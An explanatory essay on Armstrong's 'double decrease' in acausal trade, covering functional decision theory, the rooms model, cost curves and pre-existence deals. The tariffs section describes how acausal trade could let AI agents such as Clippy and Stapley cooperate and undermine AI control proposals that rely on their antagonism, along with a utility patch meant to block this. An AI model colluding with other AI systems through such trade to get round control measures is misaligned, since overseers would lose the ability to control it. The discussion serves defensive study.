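# The "double decrease" in acausal trade

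## Acausal trade and Armstrong's model of it

In 2017 Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, argued that trade between agents who can never contact one another shrinks faster than the probability that a partner exists and will return a favour. As that probability falls, each agent expects less back and so offers less, and the two reductions multiply. Armstrong called this the "double decrease". In the simplest case, halving the probability cuts the gain from trade to a quarter.

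This kind of exchange is called acausal trade. *Acausal Trade*, an encyclopedia entry on LessWrong, the forum that hosted much of this literature, defines it as two agents each benefiting by predicting what the other wants and doing it, even if neither can affect the other or has any direct evidence that the other exists. The case for acausal trade starts from a prisoner's dilemma that the players face only once.

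### Cooperating with a copy

In *Functional Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) put an agent and her perfect psychological twin in separate rooms. They cannot communicate, and both know they reason the same way. Each must cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each gets $1,000,000; if both defect, each gets $1,000. If only one defects, the defector gets $1,001,000 and the cooperator gets nothing.

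An agent who follows causal decision theory, the view that one should pick the act with the best effects, will defect. Her act has no effect on her twin's, and defecting gets her an extra $1,000 whatever the twin does. The twin reasons the same way, so they each get $1,000, when they could have had $1 million each if both had cooperated.

Functional decision theory holds that an agent should choose as if she were setting the output of her decision procedure everywhere it runs. Because the procedure also runs in the other room, she has only two outcomes to compare, both cooperating and both defecting, and she cooperates. She need not believe that her choice has any causal effect on the other room. Yudkowsky and Soares compare the situation to two working calculators on opposite sides of the globe, which both display 7336 when 6288 + 1048 is entered on each, though no signal passes between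 them. If one calculator is slightly unreliable, the link weakens but remains. This matters a good deal for trade, where the agents have only rough guesses about one another.

The idea predates functional decision theory. Douglas Hofstadter coined the word "superrationality" for it and illustrated it with a game, which the LessWrong entry retells. Twenty players who cannot communicate may each ask for a billion dollars, but the money is paid only if exactly one of them asks. Players who expect everyone else to reason as they do should each ask with probability 1/20. This gives about a 38 percent chance that someone gets the money, whereas nobody gets it if all twenty ask.

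Philosophers still dispute this. Levinstein and Soares (2020) presented functional decision theory in the *Journal of Philosophy*, in *Cheating Death in Damascus*. But a referee of the Yudkowsky and Soares paper published the referee report, as *On Functional Decision Theory*, to argue that the account is wrong. *When to take one box, when to take two* (2026) defends the causal answer to Newcomb's problem, in which a predictor fills a box with money only if it predicts that the player will leave a smaller, visible prize behind. David Lewis showed in 1979 that Newcomb's problem and the twin dilemma have the same structure, so a defence of the causal answer to one carries over to the other.

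Armstrong assumes functional decision theory without arguing for it. This is less of a weakness for the double decrease than it might seem. If causal decision theory is right, rational agents do no acausal trade of this kind, so they have no gains to lose. If functional decision theory is right but many agents don't follow it, those agents are missing partners for those who do, which is the situation the double decrease describes.

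### Partners with different values

A copy is the easiest possible partner, but according to the LessWrong entry, the agents only need some ability to predict each other. They need not be similar, want the same things, or know that the other exists. One agent might know the other's source code, be able to simulate it, or work out what any capable optimiser with a given goal would do. Reputation, retaliation and courts can't help enforce the trade, because neither agent will ever find out what the other did.

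An obvious objection is that an agent could let the other commit and then cheat. The standard answer is that the other agent would predict a disposition to back out, and so would never cooperate in the first place. But the less accurately the other agent can predict its partner, the less reason that partner has to keep its side of the bargain.

Armstrong's *Acausal trade barriers* (2015) gives a small worked example with two agents that have no causal connection. Clippy's utility is the number of paperclips in existence, and Stapley's is the number of staples. Each can cooperate by making 10 of the item the other values, or defect by making 1 of the item it values itself.

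| | Stapley cooperates | Stapley defects |
|---|---|---|
| Clippy cooperates | 10 paperclips, 10 staples | 0 paperclips, 11 staples |
| Clippy defects | 11 paperclips, 0 staples | 1 paperclip, 1 staple |

This is a prisoner's dilemma again. Armstrong stipulates that the agents are identical apart from their locations and goals, so each sees only two possible outcomes, joint cooperation and joint defection. They cooperate because joint cooperation yields ten and joint defection yields one. One commenter objected that real agents would never be so symmetrical, since staples and paperclips take different resources to make. Armstrong replied that he had assumed symmetry to get a trade he could model.

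Suppose Clippy is unsure whether Stapley exists, and assigns probability q to Stapley existing and cooperating. (This is a small extension of Armstrong's 2015 case, which has no such doubt.) If Clippy cooperates, it gives up one paperclip for certain and gains ten with probability q, so its expected net gain is 10q − 1 paperclips. This is 9 when q = 1, 4 when q = 0.5, and 0 when q = 0.1, where trade stops. Whatever the value of q, Clippy makes either ten staples or none. The second half of the double decrease, in which doubtful agents give less, can therefore appear only if agents can vary how much they give.

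### A joke about tariffs

In 2015, Armstrong wanted to prevent such deals because several of his proposals for controlling AI systems relied on the systems being antagonistic to one another, and acausal trade would have undermined that antagonism. His patch changes the agent's utility function. Suppose some almost certain event switches Clippy on. Clippy's new utility is the number of paperclips minus the number one would expect if that event had not happened. Stapley can't observe whether Clippy was ever switched on, so a cooperative Stapley makes ten paperclips either way. Those ten cancel out of Clippy's utility, but a paperclip that Clippy makes itself still counts. Cooperating is now worth about 0 to Clippy and defecting is worth 1, so Clippy defects, and Stapley, with the same patch, does too.

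A commenter objected that this is circular, because agents will obviously defect if their payoffs are changed until they do. Armstrong replied that the subtraction removes any gain an agent gets from acausal trade, without anyone having to identify that gain beforehand, and leaves the results of the agent's direct actions unchanged. His reply seems right for two agents that never interact, but it barely addresses the case of an agent that suspects it is running inside someone else's simulation, which Armstrong returned to later.

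The following day, 12 March 2015, Armstrong posted what he called an amusing thought. Acausal trade works best for an agent that expects many predictable traders to exist. He had been under the vague impression that all agents might end up modifying themselves into traders, but the patch suggested otherwise, because designers could build agents that never trade. An agent that realizes this should expect fewer partners and trade less. It should also expect the remaining partners to offer less, since they could follow the same reasoning. Armstrong asked whether he had just put "massive tariffs" on the whole network. His post already contains the double decrease, in a parenthesis and without any numbers.

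The commenters were not alarmed. One thought the patch would impose small tariffs at most in the short run, because people aren't doing much acausal trade at the moment and the patch would not change most estimates of the number of traders by much. In the medium run, this commenter thought, the patch could even make trade easier by helping people understand what others might do. In the long run, the commenter expected everyone to work everything out, so the post would make no difference. Another commenter suspected that the mutual knowledge required for serious acausal trade did not exist yet, so the patch could do little damage.

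These are good replies to the joke, but they concern the effects of publishing an argument, and it is hard to believe that one forum post changed the expectations of distant agents by much. They don't address the mechanism. If agents who reason everything through discover that most minds don't trade, then the network was always small, and those who remain in it will still make small offers.

### The rooms model

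Armstrong returned to the subject in May 2017 with an eight-part sequence called *Acausal trade*. He began by saying he had never really understood acausal trade and hoped to analyse it until he did. The second part, dated 2 June, contains the double decrease.

The model in the introduction has N rooms. Room i contains an agent with probability qᵢ. If that agent exists, it wants to maximise its own utility function uᵢ, which scores how good the world is by the agent's values. Each agent acts only in its own room, where it can accept a lower uᵢ to raise the utility function of one or more of the others. The agents never meet or interact. They can't be sure that the other rooms have anyone in them, may not know how many rooms there are, and may be uncertain what the others value. The room labels are arbitrary, so any agent can think of itself as the one in room 1.

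Clippy and Stapley fit this model as a world of two rooms, both almost certainly occupied, with only one size of deal available. *"Fully" acausal trade* (2019) distinguishes a copy of oneself in the next room, whom one will meet after both have chosen, from a copy in the next universe, whom one will never meet. Armstrong called only trade with the second copy "fully" acausal. The word "room" is therefore slightly misleading in the 2017 model, because the occupants of its rooms never meet.

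Armstrong's model leaves out a good deal, most of which he lists himself. He assumes that N is finite, though possibly large, but grants that the real universe is likely infinite. There is no agreed way to rank worlds made of infinitely many disconnected pieces. With finitely many rooms, an agent can add up what it expects to give and receive, and "fewer partners" has a plain meaning. In an infinite universe, half the traders could disappear and infinitely many would remain, so it isn't obvious what a smaller network would be.

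Armstrong also sets aside the problem of comparing utilities. Multiplying a utility function by ten doesn't change the agent's choices, so the agents' behaviour can't determine how many units of u₁ are a fair return for one unit of u₂. Armstrong takes each function with whatever scale it happens to have, which lets him put one agent's losses and another's gains into the same sum, as the later calculation requires. Choosing a scale by formula has difficulties too. In *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds*, which studies cooperation between distant agents who resemble one another, Treutlein (2023) objects that rescaling all utility functions to have equal variance can leave some agents worse off than they would be with no deal.

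Two agents who could gain from trade can usually split the gain in many ways, and agents who cannot communicate must arrive at the same split separately. Armstrong stipulates that a fair deal gives both agents the same benefit, each measured by its own utility function. This removes bargaining from the model, along with the possibility that bargaining fails. Treutlein regards the choice of split as a problem that any theory of acausal trade must address, and suggests that separated agents might converge on the Nash bargaining solution, which maximises the product of the parties' gains. Armstrong's simplification is harmless for two agents in mirror-image positions, since almost any reasonable rule would have them share equally. It starts to matter when one agent is more likely to exist than the other, or can help using fewer resources.

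Lastly, Armstrong excludes deals made before existence, in which all possible agents agree, before knowing which of them will be real, to look after one another's values. In his model, an agent who maximises u₁ but might have turned out to maximise u₂ has no obligation to promote u₂ for that reason. In *Acausal trade*, the third part of the sequence, Armstrong (2017) defends this exclusion by comparing such a deal to insurance against never existing, which an agent can take out only once it exists, when it has nothing to gain from the policy. He warned at the outset that dropping this assumption could radically change the nature of acausal trade. Dropping it does at least remove the double decrease, since *Acausal trade: full decision algorithms*, the fourth part, finds none among agents bound by such a deal.

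## Why the gains fall with the square of the probability

In the 2017 model, unlike the case of Clippy and Stapley, Armstrong lets the size of the gift vary. Each of two agents can raise the other's utility by any amount x. As an agent gives more, it loses its own utility at a rate equal to the amount it has already given. It loses almost nothing on the first small amount of help. After half a unit, it loses half as much as its partner gains from the next small amount, and after a full unit it loses as much as its partner gains.

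Adding up these costs from 0 to x gives x²/2. Treutlein adapts the case and states the same curve in terms of resources. Producing x units of utility for Bob takes x²/2 units of resources, so r units of resources produce √(2r) units of utility. Doubling Bob's utility takes four times the resources, so Armstrong's cost curve is a case of ordinary diminishing returns.

### The two-agent case

Suppose both agents certainly exist, know all of this, and follow functional decision theory. Their situations are symmetric, so each can treat its choice of x as also determining the partner's gift. Each receives x and loses x²/2 by giving, for a net gain of x − x²/2. This is largest at x = 1, where the marginal loss from giving equals the marginal gain from receiving. Each agent therefore gives 1, loses 1/2 by doing so, and ends up 1/2 better off overall.

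Now suppose each agent exists with probability q. An agent that is deliberating knows that it exists, so it is uncertain only about its partner. It loses x²/2 for certain and receives x with probability q, so its expected gain is qx − x²/2. As x increases, its expected return rises at rate q and its loss at rate x, so its expected gain is largest at x = q. It then loses q²/2 and receives q with probability q, which is worth q² in expectation, so its net expected gain is q² − q²/2 = q²/2.

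One factor of q is the chance that there is a partner. The other is the size of the partner's gift, which falls from 1 to q because the partner has the same doubts and does the same calculation. On a graph, the expected return is a square with sides of length q, and the cost is the triangle that fills half of it.

*Who's afraid of acausal trades*, a 2026 post on LessWrong, describes the behaviour as offering a high price when the trader expects delivery and a low one when it doesn't. A buyer dealing with an unreliable shop does the same. But in Armstrong's case, both parties are buyers of this kind, and each one's payment is the other's delivery.

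The right value of q is harder to determine, because an agent's own existence is evidence about what else exists, and philosophers disagree about how to weigh such evidence. Armstrong points out that his argument doesn't depend on settling this, because it concerns what happens when q changes.

### Why agents cut back

The smaller gift is the best the agents can do, even though the term "double decrease" makes it sound like a second loss. The table shows this by comparing it with two other policies. Only the first row is Armstrong's; the other two apply his cost curve to agents who behave differently.

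| Policy | Expected gain | q = 1 | q = 0.5 | q = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Give q, whether or not the partner exists | q²/2 | 0.5 | 0.125 | 0.005 |
| Give 1, but only if the partner exists | q/2 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| Give 1, whether or not the partner exists | q − 1/2 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.4 |

Agents who ignore their doubts and keep giving 1 break even at q = 0.5, and below that they do worse than if they didn't trade. Cutting back gains (1 − q)²/2 more than this policy, so it never does worse.

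The middle row is closer to ordinary commerce, where a customer keeps her money if the shop is shut. If agents knew whether they had a partner, they could give up resources only when they did. They would then make the full trade whenever it was available, and their gains would fall in proportion to q. Acausal traders can't do this because they can't tell whether they have a partner, just as Stapley couldn't tell whether anyone had switched Clippy on.

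Dividing q²/2 by q/2 leaves q, so agents who can't check gain only a fraction q of what they would gain if they could, which is half at q = 0.5 and a tenth at q = 0.1. The double decrease adds this loss to the one from partners being scarcer. The agents' ignorance of one another causes the added loss, and their caution reduces it.

### Other cost curves

The exponent of 2 comes from Armstrong's assumption that marginal cost rises linearly. He concedes that such a neat formula is unrealistic.

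If the marginal cost of giving x is x^m for some positive m, the total cost is x^(m+1)/(m+1). The agent stops where x^m = q, so it gives q^(1/m), and its expected gain is m/(m+1) times q^(1+1/m). Armstrong's case is m = 1. The table shows how much of the gain under certainty remains for several values of m.

| Marginal cost | Gain is proportional to | Left at q = 0.5 | Left at q = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
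| √x (m = 1/2) | q³ | 12.5% | 0.1% |
| x (m = 1) | q² | 25% | 1% |
| x² (m = 2) | q^1.5 | 35% | 3.2% |
| x¹⁰ (m = 10) | q^1.1 | 47% | 7.9% |

With a large m, an agent loses almost nothing by giving until the gift approaches a full unit, and then loses a great deal. Doubt therefore has little effect on the gift, which is still 0.79 at q = 0.1 and m = 10, and the gain falls almost in proportion to q. With m = 1/2, the loss becomes significant even for small gifts, the gift at q = 0.1 is only 0.01, and the fall in the gain is steeper than Armstrong's. Every curve in this family produces some double decrease, but its size varies a lot. Treutlein likewise finds that the decline is slower with logarithmic returns than with square-root returns.

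If the marginal cost is a constant c, an agent should give as much as it can while q is above c, and nothing once q is below c. The second decrease therefore happens all at once when q falls below c, instead of gradually. Clippy, which gave up one paperclip to make ten staples, was an example with c = 0.1.

In Armstrong's curve, marginal cost starts at zero, so some trade happens however small q becomes. This is probably the model's most favorable assumption for trade. If marginal cost instead started at 0.2 and then rose as before, an agent with q above 0.2 would give q − 0.2 and gain (q − 0.2)²/2. The gain would be 0.32 under certainty, 0.045 at q = 0.5, and zero at q = 0.2 and below.

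Trade would also end at some point if it took a fixed amount of resources to set up. One commenter on *Who's afraid of acausal trades* argued that any particular kind of trading partner might make up 10⁻¹⁰⁰ or less of the possibilities, too small a share to be worth even a superintelligence's attention. The figure is a guess, but thinking uses resources. If identifying a partner and working out what it wants subtracts 0.005 from the gains, trade in Armstrong's model stops being worthwhile once q falls to 0.1.

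### What goes into q

So far q has mostly been the probability that the partner exists. Armstrong means the argument to also cover doubts about what the partner values, whether it will defect, and whether the two can agree on a deal. A problem with any of these can leave an agent with nothing in return for its gift.

Suppose an agent thinks there is a 0.5 chance that its partner exists. If the partner exists, there is a 0.8 chance that it wants something the agent can guess and supply. If it does, there is a 0.5 chance that it is willing to return favours, and if it is willing, a 0.5 chance that the two arrive at compatible terms. These invented figures multiply to q = 0.1. Because the gain is proportional to q², it falls from 0.5 to 0.005, even though none of the four probabilities is extreme. Halving any one of them would cut the gain to a quarter of that.

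Each probability in this product has to be conditional on the earlier events. In *Why Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds might not be action-guiding*, DiGiovanni (2025) argues that an agent's decisions are plausibly much more correlated with those of agents who share its values than with those of agents who don't. But agents with the same values have nothing to trade, since each already does what the other wants. Suppose half of all possible partners share an agent's values and 90 percent of them would reciprocate, while only 10 percent of the other half would. The probability that a partner has different values and would reciprocate is then 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05. Using the average rate of reciprocation instead would give 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, and because the gain depends on the square of the probability, this mistake would overstate the gain by a factor of 25.

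The agents' existence can also be correlated. In a later post in his LessWrong sequence, Armstrong considers two agents who can't both exist. If either finds that it exists, it should set q to zero, however likely the other's existence seemed beforehand.

A partner should count towards q only to the extent that its giving depends on the agent's own choice. The main example in *Who's afraid of acausal trades* is a person who puts an apple in a certain spot, believing that a distant descendant of an apple-loving civilisation will donate to charity in return. A commenter asked why anyone should bother with the apple if the donor can't see it and will act on an estimate anyway. The objection is right about donors who would give regardless, so they shouldn't count towards q. If a partner would give with probability 0.7 when the agent gives and 0.6 when the agent doesn't, it should count as only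 0.1.

Treutlein's model sorts agents into types, each with its own values and circumstances, then splits each type into agents whose decisions depend on one another and agents whose decisions don't. The second group acts the same way whatever a cooperator does, so it doesn't affect the comparison between the cooperator's options. The result is the same as if the cooperator had thought that type of agent less common.

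But Treutlein also finds that when the number of agents is very large, doubting every type equally doesn't change whether a compromise is worthwhile. In a large universe, most of the loss to an agent's values comes from distant agents who share those values and cooperate when it does. Doubting everyone's cooperation equally reduces that loss as much as it reduces the benefit. Armstrong's model has only one agent for each set of values, so doubt reduces the benefit without reducing the loss. In a populous universe, general scepticism about other minds may therefore do less damage than his formula suggests, and the damage comes from scepticism directed at agents with different values.

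Agreement on terms is harder to include in q. Treutlein leaves out uncertainty about which compromise other agents will choose. Two agents with different ideas of a fair split might both give something, but not what the other expected, and a single probability of success can't represent that.

It can't represent harm either. A commenter on the apple example suggested that about half the civilisations that care about apples might object to the apple's position and fund something terrible in response. Let h be the chance that a gift of size x provokes x units of damage. The expected return on each unit is then q − h, so the agent gives q − h and gains (q − h)²/2. With q = 0.5 and h = 0.1, the gain is 0.08, compared with 0.125 when failure is harmless. If h is at least as large as q, the agent shouldn't trade.

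Finally, willingness to trade may depend on the deal. In the discussion of *If we're in a sim, it's being used for acausal trade*, another 2026 post, one participant pointed out that there are too many civilisations to simulate individually, so traders would have to simulate a sample and respond to the statistics. That tempts each civilisation to take the benefits without giving anything in return. The reply was that traders could reward only those simulated civilisations that themselves reward the ones they simulate. It is unclear whether agents could reach that arrangement. If they couldn't, q would depend partly on the trading system, and nobody could fix q before calculating the gift.

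This also assumes that both agents use the same q. Armstrong's LessWrong post on unusual agents explains why they might not. Distant partners know only general facts, such as how often life evolves, so an unusual agent can't tell them it exists. It may be quite sure that they exist while they think its existence is very unlikely, and what it receives depends on their estimate.

### Fewer partners or less certain ones

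Armstrong used the two-agent case to illustrate the broader claim that weakening a trade network in any way tends to reduce trade more than proportionally. The case doesn't show this, because it makes one partner less likely without changing the number of possible partners.

He later added a case with three agents who all certainly exist. Each can help either of the others at the original cost, and helping one doesn't change the cost of helping the other. An agent gives 1 to each partner at a total cost of 1/2 + 1/2 = 1 and receives 2, for a net gain of 1. With n certain partners, the gain is n/2. Removing half the partners halves the gain, because the remaining pairs trade as before. On these assumptions, shrinking the network produces only a single decrease.

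Armstrong answers that the double decrease returns if three or more utilities have synergies, so that an agent can help two partners together with fewer resources than it would need to help them separately. For example, if one partner wants staples and another wants green objects, a third agent can satisfy both by making green staples.

Armstrong gives no figures for synergy. In the most extreme case, a single gift of size x lowers the giver's utility by x²/2 and raises every other agent's utility by x. With n certain partners, each agent receives nx, so it should choose x = n, and it gains n²/2. Halving the number of partners then cuts the gain to a quarter. At the opposite extreme, the giver's loss depends on the total it gives, so helping one partner makes it harder to help the next. Each agent then gives 1 in total, divided among its partners, and gains 1/2 however many partners it has.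 The broader claim is therefore true under some assumptions about the giver's loss and false under others, including those in Armstrong's own example.

One formula can cover both uncertainty and network size. Suppose there are N possible partners, each with its own cost curve and a probability q of existing. The agent gives q to each, at a total cost of Nq²/2. It expects Nq partners to exist and give it q apiece, for an expected total of Nq². The net gain is therefore Nq²/2. Halving N halves this gain and halving q quarters it, even though either change halves the expected number of partners.

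If an agent has a million possible partners, each with probability q = 0.001 of existing, it expects a thousand of them to exist. It loses 0.5 in total by giving 0.001 to each possible partner and gets back about 1, so its net gain is 0.5, the same as from one certain partner. If it knew which thousand existed, it would gain 500.

The other two cost structures give very different answers for the same million.

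| How costs combine | n certain partners | N possible partners | A million at q = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All gifts draw on one rising cost | 1/2 | q²/2 | 0.0000005 |
| Each partner has a separate cost curve | n/2 | Nq²/2 | 0.5 |
| One gift helps every partner | n²/2 | (Nq)²/2 | 500,000 |

In the last row, a million partners at q = 0.001 are worth as much as a thousand certain ones. Only the expected number of partners matters there, because a gift that helps everyone still benefits the recipients who exist, even if most of the possible ones don't. Which row is most accurate depends on why helping gets harder. If each recipient's wants become harder to satisfy, as in Treutlein's version, separate curves make sense. If the giver is running short of resources that it increasingly needs for itself, the first row is closer.

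The difference between N and q also matters for Armstrong's earlier joke about tariffs. Suppose that, with separate cost curves, half of all potential traders were designed never to trade. If the others can tell which kinds of agent these are, they can stop giving to them and keep trading with the rest as before, so they lose half their gains. If they can't tell, every possible partner becomes half as likely to reciprocate, and they lose three quarters of their gains.

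## How the result depends on the agreement

The gain of q²/2 depends on an assumption about what the agents have agreed to do. In a follow-up LessWrong post about the algorithms that traders might run, Armstrong tried several agreements, and only some of them produce the double decrease.

### Waiting souls

Armstrong first considers the pre-existence deal, which he excluded from his main model. He imagines that every possible utility function has a disembodied representative, and that these "waiting souls" negotiate before the universe begins. He compares the deal to John Rawls's veil of ignorance, behind which people choose a society's rules without knowing what position they will have in it.

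The souls could agree to maximise u₁ + u₂. Armstrong objects that an agent's values would then keep their full weight as its probability of existing fell towards zero. He prefers to weight each utility by that probability. On the natural reconstruction of his rule, the souls maximise q₁u₁ + q₂u₂. Agent 1, if it exists, then gives until its marginal cost reaches q₂/q₁, and agent 2, if it exists, gives until its marginal cost reaches q₁/q₂.

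If the two agents are equally likely, both ratios equal 1, so each agent gives the full unit however small q is. Before the universe begins, Clippy's values have a probability q of gaining 1 and a probability q of losing 1/2, for an expected gain of q/2. Halving q halves this gain, so there is no double decrease.

The expected profit of q/2 includes paperclips made in universes where Clippy never exists. A Clippy that exists gives 1 without knowing whether it has a partner, so it expects to lose 0.4 when q = 0.1. Before the universe begins, that loss has a 0.1 chance of happening, so it contributes −0.04. Universes with a Stapley and no Clippy contribute 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. The total is 0.05, which matches the formula, but all of the profit comes from universes without a Clippy.

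The weights cause a separate problem when the agents are not equally likely to exist. Let q₁ = 0.2 and q₂ = 0.8, with each agent's existence independent of the other's. Agent 1 must then give 4 units, which lowers u₁ by 8, while agent 2 gives 0.25. Even before the universe begins, the expected gain for agent 1's values is 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.2 and the expected loss is 0.2 × 8 = 1.6, so a soul that knows it represents u₁ should refuse. Under equal weights, each agent gives 1, and agent 2's values have an expected net loss of 0.2.

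With these probabilities and Armstrong's cost curve, both sets of values benefit only if u₂ counts for between about 1.26 and 2 times as much as u₁. Weighting by probability makes u₂ count four times as much. Treutlein points out that once cooperation has achieved all possible mutual gains, everyone maximises a single weighted sum of utilities. But some weighted sums would not be acceptable to everyone. Armstrong's weights make more sense for a soul that doesn't know which values it will end up with than for one bargaining on behalf of particular values.

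### Existing souls

In Armstrong's second agreement, a utility counts only if its holder exists at some point in the universe. He models this by multiplying each utility by a variable that equals 1 if the agent exists and 0 if it doesn't. Agent 1 knows that it exists, so it counts u₁ in full. It multiplies u₂ by the probability that agent 2 exists given that agent 1 does. This probability is q₁₂/q₁, where q₁₂ is the probability that both exist. Agent 1 therefore gives until its marginal cost reaches q₁₂/q₁, and agent 2 gives until its own reaches q₁₂/q₂.

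For two independent agents with the same probability q, both figures equal q. Each agent gives q and expects to gain q²/2, so the double decrease returns.

But the conditional probability can be very different from q. Suppose each agent has a 0.1 chance of existing, but the same conditions produce both, so either both exist or neither does. Then q₁₂/q₁ = 1 and each gives the full unit. If the two can never coexist, existing souls give nothing, but equally likely waiting souls would still have to give 1 to benefit a being that cannot exist if the giver does.

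Armstrong also considers an agreement that counts only existing agents and weights them by probability. The double decrease remains, and the agents most likely to exist do better relative to the rest. The table applies these agreements to the unequal pair. Every row except the last reconstructs Armstrong's rules. The last row is a smaller deal chosen to leave both agents better off. The table shows the gain each agent expects once it knows it exists.

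| Agreement | Agent 1 gives | Agent 2 gives | Agent 1's expected gain | Agent 2's expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting souls, weighted by probability | 4 | 0.25 | −7.80 | +0.77 |
| Existing souls | 0.8 | 0.2 | −0.16 | +0.14 |
| Existing souls, weighted by probability | 3.2 | 0.05 | −5.08 | +0.64 |
| Smaller deal | 0.4 | 0.2 | +0.08 | +0.06 |

In the second row, agent 1 thinks its partner very likely exists, so it gives 0.8 and loses 0.8²/2 = 0.32. Agent 2 thinks agent 1 probably doesn't exist, so it gives only 0.2. Agent 1 expects to receive 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16, so its net expected gain is q₁q₂ − q₂²/2 = −0.16. Agent 2 also expects to receive 0.16, but it loses only 0.02 by giving. On these terms, any agent less than half as likely to exist as its partner expects to lose by trading.

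### Agents who trade only for advantage

Agent 1 need not accept that loss. Armstrong describes "advantage only" agents, who look at a trade network's actual and potential members and join only if they gain by it. Such agents judge every deal against not trading at all. Armstrong says they make any double decrease worse, because agents who would have maximised a mixture of utilities at their own expense now stay out. In the example, agent 2 can predict that agent 1 will refuse, so it gives nothing either and loses its 0.14.

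If agent 1 refuses the existing-souls deal, both agents can still gain from the smaller deal in the table, but some of the value is lost. If each agent's gain is multiplied by its chance of existing, the existing-souls deal is worth 0.2 × (−0.16) + 0.8 × 0.14 = 0.08 in total, and the smaller deal is worth 0.064. The existing-souls terms maximise this total, so any terms agent 1 would accept must yield less. The agents also have to settle on the same smaller deal without talking.

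The unusual agents in Armstrong's other LessWrong post, who can't tell distant traders that they exist, are likely to be in agent 1's position. If agent 1's probability were 0.01 instead of 0.2, it would still give 0.8 and lose 0.32 under the existing-souls terms, in return for an expected 0.008. Agent 2 would also expect to receive only 0.008, so it would lose little if agent 1 refused.

Armstrong imagines a type of agent that is either almost infinitely rare or somewhat more common. A member of that type should take its own existence as evidence that the type is more common. But only other members can make the same update, so it will trade little with anyone else. Trading with other members is of little benefit if they also share its values.

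In Armstrong's other example, a population of humans all want the same thing, and one of them will become "utility-dictator", with the power to decide for everyone. By coincidence, the person chosen makes decisions in a way unconnected to how the others make theirs. Distant traders have predicted how humans in general behave, but they can't know about this person. The dictator can therefore refuse to give anything without changing what those traders do for humanity. Armstrong concludes that defecting can be rational in many such cases, and more so if the dictator's values differ from everyone else's, because the trade then brings the dictator almost nothing.

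A community can't plan to exploit this, because if it deliberately arranged for such a person to take charge, the choice would no longer be an unlikely accident and distant traders could anticipate it. Armstrong adds that things might be different for an agent that suspects it is in a simulation, though he doubts that simulating unusual agents would tell anyone much. He thinks there may be no acausal trade at all if every agent is unusual enough and their values are distinct enough.

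### Insurance that arrives too late

Under the waiting souls' deal, rare agents couldn't opt out and doubt wouldn't shrink the gifts. The double decrease would not apply to existing agents if they had a good reason to honour that deal, but Armstrong argues on LessWrong that they have none.

Armstrong's argument depends on who profits from a change of decision theory. An agent that follows causal decision theory does badly in Newcomb's problem. If it could, it would rewrite itself to take only the opaque box whenever the predictor acts after the rewrite, because this would make it richer. Armstrong finds no similar profit in honouring a pre-existence deal.

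He draws a parallel with a case from Vladimir Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009). Omega, an honest and reliable predictor, tosses a fair coin. It lands tails, and Omega asks for $100. If it had landed heads, Omega would have paid $10,000, but only to someone who would pay the $100 on tails. Before the toss, a policy of paying has an expected value of $4,950, which is half of $10,000 minus half of $100. After the coin lands tails, paying loses $100 and gains nothing.

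Armstrong accepts that an agent should commit to paying if it thinks of the game early enough. If it first hears of the game after the coin has landed, he says, it has been lucky and has no reason to undo its luck. He also replaces the coin with the fact that 17 × 19 = 323. Armstrong thinks an agent that is briefly unsure of the product would do better to check the multiplication than to use that moment to commit to paying.

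An agent can usually make its commitments early, but not before it exists. Suppose Omega says there was an even chance that someone with radically different and stupid values would have been born in the agent's place. If Omega had simulated both candidates beforehand and let them negotiate, each simulation would have gained by agreeing to look after the other's values. The agent that was actually born doesn't gain from such an agreement, even at the first moment of its life, though it might if it can't tell whether it is the simulation.

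In the rooms model, an existing agent still profits from waiting-souls terms when q is above 0.5, so "never profitable" is slightly too strong. These terms combine insurance with an ordinary trade, since the partner may well exist. But the agent does better under existing-souls terms unless both agents are certain to exist.

### The updateless reply

The best case for honouring the deal comes from updateless decision theory, under which an agent follows whatever policy looked best on its prior, the probabilities it started with before it observed anything. An agent that knows it will play Nesov's game tomorrow would want to bind itself today to paying. If it would otherwise refuse when the time came, it would want to rewrite itself, which an updateless agent wouldn't need to do. A commenter on Nesov's post argued that if you want to be the sort of person who pays in that situation, you have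 to pay when it arises.

An updateless agent can treat its own existence as one more observation. If it shouldn't abandon a good policy after seeing a coin land tails, it is not obvious why it should abandon one after learning that it exists. At q = 0.1, the expected value by Clippy's values is 0.05 under waiting-souls terms and 0.0095 under existing-souls terms, if one counts the paperclips in every possible universe. A paperclip maximiser has no obvious reason to leave out the paperclips in universes where no maximiser exists.

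*The Counterfactual Prisoner's Dilemma* (2019) offers an argument that doesn't depend on caring about unrealised possibilities. Omega tosses a coin and asks the player for $100 whichever way it lands. It then pays the player $10,000 if it predicts that they would have paid had the coin landed the other way. Players who always pay end up $9,900 ahead either way, while players who refuse because they care only about the actual result get nothing. *The Refined Counterfactual Prisoner's Dilemma* (2026) changes the stakes so that refusing to pay $1 leads to $1 million of damage.

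This shows that ignoring what one would have done in other circumstances can leave a player worse off, but not that Nesov's player should pay. A commenter on the 2019 post argued that the payer in the new game is helping her actual self, because her actual and counterfactual decisions are correlated, as in the twin prisoner's dilemma. In the mugging, only a counterfactual self benefits. The author agreed that paying in one game doesn't commit anyone to paying in the other, and later suggested making the two payments unequal, so that a player couldn't assume both decisions would match. Even then, the reward would go to someone who exists, whereas an agent that honours a deal with a being that can't coexist with it gets no reward.

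Abram Demski's *Two Types of Updatelessness* (2018) distinguishes "all-upside" problems, in which ignoring an observation benefits the agent making the decision, from "mixed-upside" problems such as the mugging, in which it benefits other possible selves that the agent no longer believes in. In mixed-upside problems, whether ignoring the observation is worthwhile depends entirely on the prior. By this standard, the insurance in a pre-existence deal is mixed-upside.

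Even the mugging is less clear-cut than it seems, because the best policy depends on the prior. A commenter on Nesov's post proposed a second predictor, No-mega, who gives $10,000 to people who would have refused Omega. With Nesov's dollar amounts, a policy of paying is better only if the chance of meeting No-mega instead of Omega is below about one third. A pre-existence deal requires a much more extensive prior, which must include probabilities for every possible agent and be shared by all of them.

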